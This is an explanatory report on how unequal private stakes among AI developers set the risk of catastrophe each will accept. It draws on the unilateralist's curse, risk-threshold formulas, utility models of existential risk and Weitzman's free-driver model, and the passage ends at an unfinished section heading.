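# Unequal private stakes among AI developers and the threshold for proceeding

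## Several developers, one shared risk, different payoffs

Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and each decides largely for itself when to take the next step. Some steps may risk catastrophe, for example if people lose control of a system more capable than themselves. The harm would reach far beyond the company that caused it, while the revenue, share value and prestige from a success would go mainly to the company that took the step. Some companies stand to gain much more than others, so developers who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to accept it.

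Suppose three developers agree that a planned step carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Two refrain and the third proceeds. Everyone, including the two that refrained, now faces the risk. The third developer may be as well informed as the others and still proceed because it has more to gain from success or less to lose from failure, which makes a 15% risk acceptable to it but not to them.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use the same 15% figure in a model of two rival states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically useful work) or pause. They chose it partly because, in surveys covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The figure is therefore a reasoned guess, and the median forecast for human extinction is lower, nearer 5%. In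 one region of the model, called "Subversion", the leading state pauses while the one behind it races. The two states differ only in which is ahead, since racing is equally dangerous whichever state does it and a catastrophe harms both equally.

Real developers have not agreed on the probability of catastrophe. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a less specific, one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Tan (2025) quotes it in full in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. All three companies continued to build AI. Assuming an agreed probability, p, is still useful because it rules out different risk estimates as an explanation for developers' choices. If developers accept the same p and act differently, the reason must lie in how they value the outcomes.

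### Who can proceed in late 2026

Here, proceeding means training, releasing or otherwise advancing an AI system that carries some chance of catastrophe for everyone. Training counts because a system can be dangerous inside the company before any customer has used it. Release often comes in stages. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, for instance, OpenAI opened the model to some organisations on the first day and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and outside programmers within days. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

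Few companies can take such a step first. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as mainly a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, the ability to build them is spread across dozens of companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips.

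The best models with published weights are only months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the benchmark score of each leading model with published weights and found when a publicly available closed model had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The true gaps may be wider, since the leading companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private. Even so, a step open to three companies in September may be open to several more by the following spring, so any count of who can proceed goes out of date quickly.

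None of these companies can act entirely as it chooses. In July, Li (2026) reported in *AI's new gatekeepers* that governments increasingly wanted a say in when frontier systems are released and who may use them. In August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood among the leading developers to a motor race under a caution flag, though they had no formal agreement to slow down. The lull was short, at least in public releases. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was available on 1 September, thirteen days after Siegler's column, and scored higher than any previous public model.

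### The unilateralist's curse

The best-known account of why one actor goes ahead when others hold back is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). It describes a group in which every member cares only about the common good and any member can take some action alone, whatever the others think. Such a group will still act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is likely to be wrong.

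In the model, N agents each decide whether to take an action. Nobody knows v, the action's true value to the common good. Each agent's estimate equals v plus a random estimation error, independent of everyone else's, and the agent acts if its estimate is above zero.

Now let v be negative, so that nobody ought to act. An agent goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −v. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. One agent then refrains with probability F(−v), and all N refrain with probability F(−v) multiplied by itself N times. The probability P that at least one of them acts is what remains:

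P = 1 − F(−v)^N

If v = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. (This is the chance of a misjudgment and is unrelated to the 15% chance of a catastrophe in the opening example.) With five agents, the chance that nobody acts is 0.841 to the fifth power, or about 0.42, so the chance that somebody acts is about 58%. The same formula gives the other rows.

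| Agents able to act alone | Chance that at least one acts (v = −1) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 40.4% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

The agents in the table are unbiased, so they err toward optimism as often as toward pessimism. But optimistic errors have more effect, because a single agent who acts commits the whole group, even if all the others refrain. If v were +1, the five agents would miss the benefit only if all of them were too pessimistic at once, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value, and so tends to overpay.

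Joseph Rotblat's story fits the model well. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, saw that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an immensely powerful bomb. He at first decided to tell no one, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, fear of a German bomb changed his mind, and his conversations with colleagues set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether speaking up was a mistake, but the case fits the mechanism they describe, in which many people could have released the information and one person's estimate was enough for it to get out.

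The model assumes that agents err independently, which is a strong assumption for AI developers, who read the same research and hire from one another. If all five agents made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrongful act would fall to 16%, the same as for a single agent. The model also assumes that agents are naive. A more careful agent would reason that its decision matters only when everyone else has declined, and that this is evidence of having been too hopeful. It would then demand a higher estimate before acting. In a version of the model where v is as likely to be positive as negative, Bostrom and colleagues put the best cut-off at 0.54 for two agents and at 1 for four, instead of zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also discusses such careful agents, and objects that people in informal discussion treat the curse as a flaw of agents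 in general.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and many people are glad he did, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They answer that acting alone can do good where other pressures make people too deferential. The tendency to act too often would still exist, but those pressures would offset it.

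### When the agents want different things

The model depends on v, the value of the action, being the same for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues state explicitly that this value does not depend on who takes the action. They measure it by the action's contribution to the common good, which they define loosely enough to suit most moral theories. They also say that their agents "simply disagree" about what would be best for all, and that self-interest does not cause the curse.

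This is why the proposed remedies start with sharing information. If the agents pool their evidence and reach the same estimate, the curse disappears. The three developers in the opening example already agree on the probability of catastrophe. If they also agreed on everything that success and failure would mean for the world, then in the model they would all act or all refrain. So if one still proceeds while two refrain, estimation error cannot be the cause.

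The missing element is the private stake, which is what a developer gains or loses from proceeding apart from the effect on the common good. Suppose five developers know for certain that the value of proceeding for the common good is v = −1. If they care only about the common good, none proceeds. If one of them also has a private gain worth 1.5 on the same scale, proceeding is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to that developer, even when it gives full weight to the harm to everyone, so it proceeds every time. Better forecasting would not change its decision, because it already knows v.

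The 2013 working paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, note 8) observes that self-interested agents can make the wrong decision for the common good for two reasons. The first is that private and common interest may diverge, so that an action is good for the agent but bad for everyone taken together, as when a company rushes out a dangerous system and earns a fortune. This is the problem of unequal private stakes. The second is that the agent may overestimate what it will gain, as when a company releases the same system expecting a fortune and is ruined. Accurate figures in advance might have stopped the second company, but they would have encouraged the first.

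Actual decisions often mix estimation error with private stakes. Bostrom and colleagues use Thomas Austin as a historical example of misjudgment. Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly expecting them to do "little harm" and to offer "a spot of hunting". The first expectation was an estimation error, and the rabbits went on to ruin large areas of farmland. The hunting was a private stake. Other landowners could have imported rabbits too, but one with no taste for hunting would have had less reason to take the chance.

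Motives are also hard to judge from outside. In another note to the working paper, about a cartel of mafia bosses, Bostrom and colleagues remark that self-interested people may believe they are acting for the common good. A developer with a great deal to gain may sincerely believe that the world needs its next model. Continued disagreement after everyone has seen the evidence does not prove that a private stake is the cause, because well-informed and well-meaning people often keep disagreeing. The clearest sign of a private stake's influence would be developers in similar positions making similar choices, whatever they say about the risk.

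AI developers can have several kinds of private stake. Market position matters because a company that depends on having the best model loses customers when a rival overtakes it, while a company with other profitable businesses has less to lose by waiting. Equity gives founders and staff a personal share in any rise in the company's value. Mission is a stake when people believe the world will be better off if their own organisation, and no other, builds the most powerful systems. That belief breaks the assumption that an action has the same value whoever performs it. National advantage becomes a private stake when a government wants a lead over a rival state and rewards the companies that provide it. Exposure to harm matters too, since owners who would bear only a small part of the damage have less reason to hold back, although in some models, including Tan's, a catastrophe harms every competitor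 equally.

These stakes are hard to add up, but they all affect the developer's risk threshold, p*, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it still prefers to proceed. The threshold rises with what the developer itself would gain from success and falls with what it would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose the three developers in the opening example have thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. If a step carries a 15% risk, only the third would proceed, as in that example. At 3% all of them would proceed, and at 25% none would.

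## How gains and losses set the risk a developer will accept

Suppose a single developer can take a risky step, and nobody else will take it if this developer doesn't. The developer gains G if the step goes well and loses L if it ends in catastrophe. Both amounts are measured relative to the developer's position if it doesn't take the step.

With a probability p of catastrophe, the expected gain is (1 − p)G and the expected loss is pL. The developer prefers to proceed when

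(1 − p)G > pL

Moving every term that contains p to one side gives G > p(G + L). The developer therefore proceeds whenever p is below its risk threshold:

p* = G / (G + L)

Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a catastrophe but would gain different amounts from success.

| Gain if it goes well (G) | Loss in a catastrophe (L) | Risk threshold (p*) | Expected value of proceeding at p = 15% |
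|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4.8% | −10.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.1% | −6.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 28.6% | +19 |

At an agreed risk of 15%, only the third proceeds, as in the opening example.

A developer's threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L. A small company that would gain 4 and lose 10 has the same threshold as a large one that would gain 40 and lose 100. If the third developer had 400 to lose, its threshold would fall to 9.1%, the same as the second's, although its gain would still be four times as large. So the developer with the most to gain is not always the most willing to proceed, because it may also have much more to lose.

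The formula includes only two outcomes, with no partial failures, and omits the developer's option to wait while the step becomes safer. It also assumes that holding back prevents the harm, which is false if a rival would take the same step anyway.

### The developer's share of the gain and of the harm

Whether a threshold is too high or too low depends on what everyone else stands to gain and lose. Let B be society's total gain if the step goes well and D its total harm if catastrophe follows. Someone who weighed everybody's interests would accept a risk of up to B / (B + D).

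The developer receives only a fraction of the gain, its upside share a, and bears only a fraction of the harm, its downside share d. So G = aB and L = dD. Putting these into the formula and writing the result as odds (the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of success) gives

p* / (1 − p*) = (a/d) × (B/D)

Suppose the harm would be ten times the gain, so that B/D = 1/10. Society's threshold is then 1/11, or 9.1%. A developer that would collect 5% of the gain and bear 1% of the harm has a/d = 5. Its threshold odds are 5 × 1/10 = 1/2, which correspond to a probability of 33%. If it would instead collect 1% of the gain and bear 5% of the harm, then a/d = 1/5, its threshold odds are 1/50, and the probability is about 2%.

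The first developer would accept a 20% risk that is a bad bet for society, while the second would refuse a 5% risk that is worth taking. A developer with equal shares of the gains and losses has the same threshold as society, even if it is entirely selfish and both shares are tiny.

In the winner-take-all version of Tan's two-rival case, the leader collects the whole prize but counts only its own ruin, although the catastrophe would ruin the follower too. In this report's terms, the leader has an upside share of 1 and a downside share of one half, so a/d = 2. Ignoring development costs, if this leader would accept a risk of one in three, society would accept only one in five. Tan concludes that voluntary caution alone cannot close this gap, even when the leader fully counts its own expected losses.

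### Innovators usually keep little of what they create

There is a serious case that developers are too cautious. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that companies introducing new technology captured only around 3% of the total social returns from major advances in the second half of the twentieth century, according to *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). Customers got most of the rest, through better and cheaper products.

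Suppose an AI developer would also keep 3% of the gain, but courts would make it pay for all the harm. If the gain is a tenth of the harm (B/D = 1/10), the developer would accept at most a 0.3% chance of disaster, while society would accept up to 9.1%. The developer would turn down a system with a 2% chance of disaster even though the world would be better off taking that chance. For accidents that a company can survive and pay for, this is a reason to expect too little innovation.

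The surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow a rough test of whether the 3% figure fits AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and twelve months, this comes to a benefit of about $172 billion a year beyond what users pay. They compared this with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion in 2025. On those figures, the companies collect about 8% of the combined value.

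Other estimates give similar results. The same team's estimate for July 2025 was $116 billion, which would put the companies' share nearer 11%. For 2024, Collis calculated that about 93% of US gains went to consumers and about 7% to the companies. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, estimates the benefit to users at $183 billion in July 2026, though the average user valued the tools slightly less than in March.

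The comparison understates the companies' share of the value by leaving out what businesses pay. It also overstates that share, because it sets worldwide revenue against American benefits and because the companies spend much of their revenue on running the models. The benefit depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. At most, the figures support the claim that users get most of the value from consumer chatbots, as with earlier inventions.

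That may not hold for the advances that carry a risk of catastrophe. A company whose systems could do most paid work might keep a much larger share of the gains, or competition from models with published weights might drive its prices down. Nobody has data on either outcome.

A developer's share of the gains also has to be compared with its share of the harm. A developer that keeps 3% of the gain is too cautious only if it would bear more than 3% of the harm. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the staff and owners of a 10,000-person company would account for about one death in 800,000, and the law often caps the owners' financial losses. Nordhaus's finding is therefore good evidence that developers are too cautious about ordinary accidents, but poor evidence that they are too cautious about extinction, unless the people in charge care a great deal about everybody else.

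### Why more money does not raise the threshold in proportion

Comparing money with lives can produce strange answers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses a standard value of $10 million for a statistical life. Economists derive such figures from what people pay to reduce small risks of death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000. For a founder who expects to make $1 billion, G = 1,000 and L = 10 (in millions of dollars), so the formula gives a threshold of 99%, even though hardly anyone would accept a 99% chance of death for any sum.

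G and L should be measured in utility, which is what economists call the value of an outcome to the person deciding, rather than in dollars. The first $10 million may transform a person's life, but the hundredth $10 million changes it very little.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applied this idea to AI in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). His measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value is a number called gamma (γ). When γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. When γ = 2, it cuts that value to a quarter. Writing c for consumption and ū for a constant that makes life worth living, the utility of a year of life is

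u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), if γ is any other number

Jones sets the utility of death at zero and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American figures of about $250,000 and $40,000.

Under these assumptions, with present consumption set to 1, the average person loses 6 units of utility a year in a catastrophe, so L = 6. If γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A permanent tenfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 6.9, so G = 0.9 and the threshold formula gives 0.9 / 6.9, or 13%. The table repeats the calculation for other gains, assuming that consumption would otherwise stay at its present level.

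| Consumption after success | Threshold, γ = 1 | Threshold, γ = 2 | Threshold, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times present level | 10.4% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| 10 times | 27.7% | 13.0% | 7.6% |
| 100 times | 43.4% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 times | 53.5% | 14.3% | 7.7% |

With γ = 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so raising consumption from ten times its present level to a thousand times adds about one percentage point to the threshold at γ = 2 and almost nothing at γ = 3. With γ = 1 there is no ceiling, and the acceptable risk keeps rising with consumption.

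### How much risk Jones's models accept

Jones considers society as a whole, with everyone sharing equally in the gains and the danger. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use the AI.

The loss from running the AI for one more year is 1% of the value of a year of life. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption, so the loss is 0.06 of a year's consumption. The gain is 0.10, so running the AI is worthwhile. But as people grow richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

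If γ = 1, society stops only after consumption has risen about 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ = 3, it stops after about two and a half years, with a total risk of 2%.

The answer is just as sensitive to the chance of extinction. If that chance is 2% a year, the first year brings a loss of 0.12 and a gain of only 0.10, so society should never start under any of the three values of γ. Jones describes his two risk figures as "completely made up", and the result is most useful as a warning about how much depends on them.

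His second model calculates the largest extinction risk worth accepting for various rewards, so the risk doesn't have to be guessed. Society makes a single choice, and any catastrophe happens at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% chance of dying each year. The rewards considered include an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite immediately.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
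|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar conclusion across a wider set of scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)*. If the danger cannot be eliminated, their planner may prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. They find that this result can reverse only if utility has no upper bound.

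These models suggest that existing wealth should make a person less willing to risk death for further gains. Jones notes that rich people would be much less willing than poor people to gamble their lives for higher living standards. Under his assumptions, with γ = 2, an average American would accept a 13% risk of death for a tenfold rise in consumption, while someone who already consumes ten times the average would accept only 1.3% for another tenfold rise. On this account, a billionaire founder has little reason to risk death for a second billion.

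Founders may not be typical, however. In his 2025 slides, Jones wonders beside the 33% result whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If their γ is close to 1, the rich person in the last example would accept a risk of about 22%. This is only a possibility, because neither model measures how AI founders feel about risk. Money also buys things other than consumption, such as influence, which need not lose their value at the same rate. An investor with a small part of a large fortune in AI may value each extra dollar almost equally, at least while the danger is to the investment and not to the investor's life.

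### Longer life as a private gain

The last two columns of Jones's table show a reward that the ceiling does not limit. If AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less but have more reason to want extra years in which to enjoy what they have. Jones attributes the increase to longer life and extinction being "in the same units", since both change a person's chance of being alive.

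*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people alive today and compares developing superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal illness. Bostrom supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%.

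This result applies the threshold formula to a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360. The threshold is so high because the gain is so large. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20/60, or 33%. Each additional year of life may also be worth less than the one before, and Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. But he uses a curvature of only 0.26 for years of life, from health economics research, compared with the 2 or 3 that Jones favours for consumption. In the simple version of the model, this curvature lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%.

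Age and health affect the stake because they change what a person has to lose. In the next table, the gain is 20 years for everyone, but the years a person could otherwise expect to live vary.

| Years left without the step | Risk threshold if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|
| 60 | 25% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 1 | 95% |

Suppose that the person with 10 years left runs an AI company and that the average person has 40. Both would gain 20 years from success, but the executive has only a quarter as much life to lose. In the share formula this has the same effect as a/d = 4, and it would make the executive too willing to proceed even with no shares in the company and no interest in profit. The hope of a longer life is a private stake only to the extent that a person's prospects differ from other people's. An executive with average prospects would have the same threshold as society, because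 that hope would raise the acceptable risk equally for both.

With a gain as large as 1,400 years, age hardly affects whether to go ahead, since even someone with 60 years left would accept a risk of up to about 96%. Age matters more for how long to wait. In one set of results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the initial risk is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. The best delay for the average person is then about eight months, or 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. With an initial risk of 50% and no discounting, the best delay is 9.4 years. A healthy young person can expect to live through that delay, but someone who is gravely ill cannot. Bostrom therefore expects the old, the sick and the poor to have an interest in an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

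In the same models, building a system and releasing it are separate steps. For many settings, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could learn most about safety once they had the real system to study.

Counting future generations has a large effect on the risk these models find acceptable, but does not always lower it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. Jones's figures partly support this. When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about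 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too.

Self-interest alone does not determine what people want. Bostrom notes that an old person may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and that others may want an earlier one for glory, profit or influence. Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he wants to live to 65 without dying in an AI catastrophe first. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

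## Why the developer with the most to gain decides

When several developers can each take the same step without anyone's permission, one of them will take it if the risk they agree on is below the highest threshold in the group. The three developers with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% have an average threshold of 11.7%, but the group still runs a 15% risk because the developer with the 20% threshold will proceed.

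Adding a developer can raise the highest threshold but cannot lower it. A fourth developer with a threshold of 2% would reduce the average to about 9%, but it would not change the risk the group is prepared to run, because its refusal to take a step would not stop the others from taking it. A fourth developer with a threshold of 40% would double that risk.

How fast it rises depends on how much developers differ. Suppose each developer's threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30%.

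| Developers able to act alone | Expected average threshold | Expected highest threshold | Chance that at least one accepts a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 33% |
| 3 | 15% | 22.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 15% | 25% | 87% |
| 10 | 15% | 27.3% | 98% |

If all ten had the same threshold, the group would be no keener than any one of them.

Incentives that look balanced across an industry can still produce a reckless result. Take the earlier case in which the harm would be ten times the gain, so that society would accept a risk of up to 9.1%. Suppose five developers have upside shares that are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 times their downside shares. Their thresholds are then 2%, 4.8%, 9.1%, 16.7% and 33.3%. The middle developer's threshold matches society's, but the group will take any step with a risk below 33.3%, because the developer with the most to gain relative to its own loss decides for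 all five.

If each developer could block the step, the one with the 2% threshold would decide instead, much as a single permanent member can veto a resolution of the United Nations Security Council. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

### Separating private stakes from estimation error

Real developers differ both in what they would gain and in how they judge an action, and the model of the curse can include both. As before, v is the action's true value to the common good. Let b_i be agent i's private stake on the same scale, and e_i its estimation error. The agent acts if

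v + b_i + e_i > 0

In the earlier group of five agents, v = −1 and somebody acts 58% of the time even with no private stakes. Any four of them all refrain in about half of cases. If the fifth has a private gain of b = 1, which exactly offsets the harm it counts, it refrains only half the time, and the chance that somebody acts rises to 75%. With b = 2, it refrains 16% of the time and the chance rises to 92%.

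One agent's private loss does little to offset another's private gain. If one of the five has b = 2 and another has b = −2, the average stake is zero, but at least one agent still acts 91% of the time. The reluctant agent can only withhold its own action, and it would probably have done that anyway.

If the five agents share their evidence by averaging their independent estimates, they all have the same error, and its standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.45. The next table gives the chance that at least one agent acts, with v still at −1.

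| What the agents know | No private stakes | One agent has b = 1 | One agent has b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has only its own estimate | 58% | 75% | 92% |
| All use the average of five estimates | 1.3% | 50% | 98.7% |
| All know v exactly | 0% | Agent is indifferent | 100% |

Sharing evidence almost eliminates the harmful action when no agent has a private stake, but makes it more likely when one agent has a private stake of b = 2. That agent's gain outweighs the harm it takes into account, so it holds back only when its estimate is too pessimistic. Sharing evidence makes such errors less common.

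The higher threshold that careful agents set themselves does not remove the influence of a private stake either. It corrects only an agent's estimate of what the action would do for the world, so the agent can apply it in full and still go ahead because of the revenue it expects.

Unequal stakes can also distort the evidence developers share. Li, Rosen and Suen (2001), in *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, find that committees improve decisions by pooling what their members know, but that conflicting preferences encourage members to exaggerate or obscure it. A developer has a reason to play down a worrying test result if it wants to proceed, or to exaggerate it if it wants everyone to stop.

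The difficulty is greatest where a decision needs everyone's consent. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, a paper in the *American Political Science Review*, shows that debate under a unanimity rule can bring out all the evidence only if everyone knows that the members have the same preferences. Restraint among AI developers needs this kind of consent because it works only if all of them hold back. Developers who want different things will therefore find it harder to agree on p, and some of their apparent disagreement about danger may be bargaining.

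Voting is more promising, because a binding majority vote would give the decision to the developer with the middle threshold. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents act as the majority decides, whatever they privately believe. But the keenest developer would have to give up a step it expects to profit from. They describe five nations considering a project with worldwide effects. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result.

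They also point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because some agents thought the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability to take it. Private stakes can skew the group in a similar way. A company that expected to gain little from advanced AI had less reason to build the teams and data centres, so the companies at the frontier probably include many of those that expected to gain the most.

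### Careful agents with different interests

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* analyzes the case where every agent allows for its own optimism. The post uses an example from Bostrom and colleagues, in which scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish the discovery. It assumes that publication is equally likely to be good or bad for the world, and that every scientist wants only the right outcome. Each scientist forms a private impression that is correct with a known probability, and any one of them can publish alone.

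Suppose 15 scientists each form an impression of whether publication would be harmful, and each impression is 75% accurate. If publication would be harmful and everyone acts on their own impression, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 98.7%.

A careful scientist would take the silence of the other 14 scientists as a warning and stay silent too. But if they all reason this way, they stay silent whatever their own impressions are, so their silence carries no information. One scientist's good impression is then the best evidence available, which is a reason to publish.

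The way out of this circle is to publish only some of the time. In the post's equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing strategy alone, a scientist with a good impression publishes about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is then published 43% of the time and a useful one goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would cut both errors to about 2%. Careful reasoning helps a great deal, but it does not make acting alone safe. According to the post, the chance of a mistake can be close to zero or close to one, depending on how accurate the impressions are and how sure the scientists want to be.

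The argument weakens when interests differ. It starts by assuming that a scientist's choice makes no difference if somebody else publishes, which holds only for people who care solely about the outcome. A developer earns revenue from its own release even if a rival has released a similar system, so it has a reason to release in cases that the careful scientist ignores.

Its second step treats other people's restraint as evidence of danger. Suppose one of the 15 scientists would win a prize for the paper, and so would publish whenever the chance of its doing good is above 20%. Even after a bad impression, that chance is 25%. If the other 14 expect this scientist to publish, they lose nothing by staying silent, whatever they think of the paper. Their silence is then not evidence of danger, and this scientist publishes whether the impression is good or bad. This is also an equilibrium, though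 there may be others, and it means that a harmful paper is always published.

An earlier proof also depends on identical preferences. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, considers agents who cannot communicate, are equally likely to see any given evidence, and value every outcome identically. The paper proves that if they all follow the best shared strategy, no agent can do better by deviating alone. If that strategy involves chance, as it does for the 15 scientists, a single agent can change its own odds without affecting the expected result.

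A slight private gain is enough to make an indifferent agent proceed. If one scientist began to publish whenever their impression was good and the others did not adjust, the chance of a harmful paper would rise from 43% to about 55%. The chance of losing a useful paper would fall from 18% to 5%, so the group would be no worse off on average. Small private stakes can therefore disrupt the careful strategy without doing much damage, but large ones can defeat its purpose.

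A developer that cannot tell why its rivals are holding back still has some reason to reconsider, because they may have seen something alarming rather than just having less to gain. Companies seem capable of this kind of reasoning. The post cites a 2003 study of federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But those firms were protecting their own profits. A developer that corrects for its optimism equally well will avoid harming itself but may still take steps that are bad for everyone else.

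### Free drivers

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which nobody makes errors. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2015) considers a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. He cites a rough cost of $8 billion a year, which even a medium-sized economy could afford. A country suffering badly from heat might want a lot of cooling, while others might fear damage to the ozone layer or to rainfall.

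Cutting carbon emissions is expensive, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others and the world does too little. Economists call this free riding. Cooling the planet with particles in the atmosphere creates the opposite danger, because it is so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling can impose more than the others want. Weitzman calls such a country a free driver.

In the model, each nation i has a preferred level of cooling, x_i, and y is the level the world gets. Each citizen loses λ for every unit of cooling above the preferred level and 1 − λ for every unit below it. Weitzman takes λ to be more than one half, since too much cooling seems more dangerous than too little. Any nation can add particles at no cost and nobody can remove them. As long as y is below some nation's preferred level, that nation adds more, so the process stops only at

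y = the highest x_i

Only the most eager nation gets the level it prefers. Suppose three nations of equal population prefer levels of 2, 6 and 10, and λ = 0.75. The table shows the combined losses of one citizen from each nation.

| Level of cooling | Combined loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 |
| 2 (best for the three together) | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 10 (the free driver's choice) | 9 |

The free driver's choice causes three times the loss of the best level and twice the loss of no cooling. These ratios depend on λ, and below λ = 0.6 the three nations would be better off with the free driver's choice than with no cooling. Weitzman acknowledges that this can happen. Similarly, a developer with an unusually high threshold may sometimes take a step that most people would prefer to no step.

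In Weitzman's model every nation knows exactly what it wants, so better forecasts would not change the result. Bostrom and colleagues also use the example of spraying particles to cool the planet, but in their version 19 of 20 nations decline and the last goes ahead because it has judged the common good differently. One nation sprays in both cases, but sharing evidence might stop only the one that had misjudged the common good. Weitzman's free driver would need another reason to stop, such as the binding supermajority vote he proposes.

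The model depends on the action being hard to undo. If nations could freely reverse it, Weitzman finds, the outcome would be undefined, because each nation would keep resetting the level. He also admits that giving every nation the same λ is a very strong assumption. His calculation of the best level depends on that assumption, but the free driver would set the actual level even without it, because any nation that wants more cooling will add it.

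### A laboratory test of free driving

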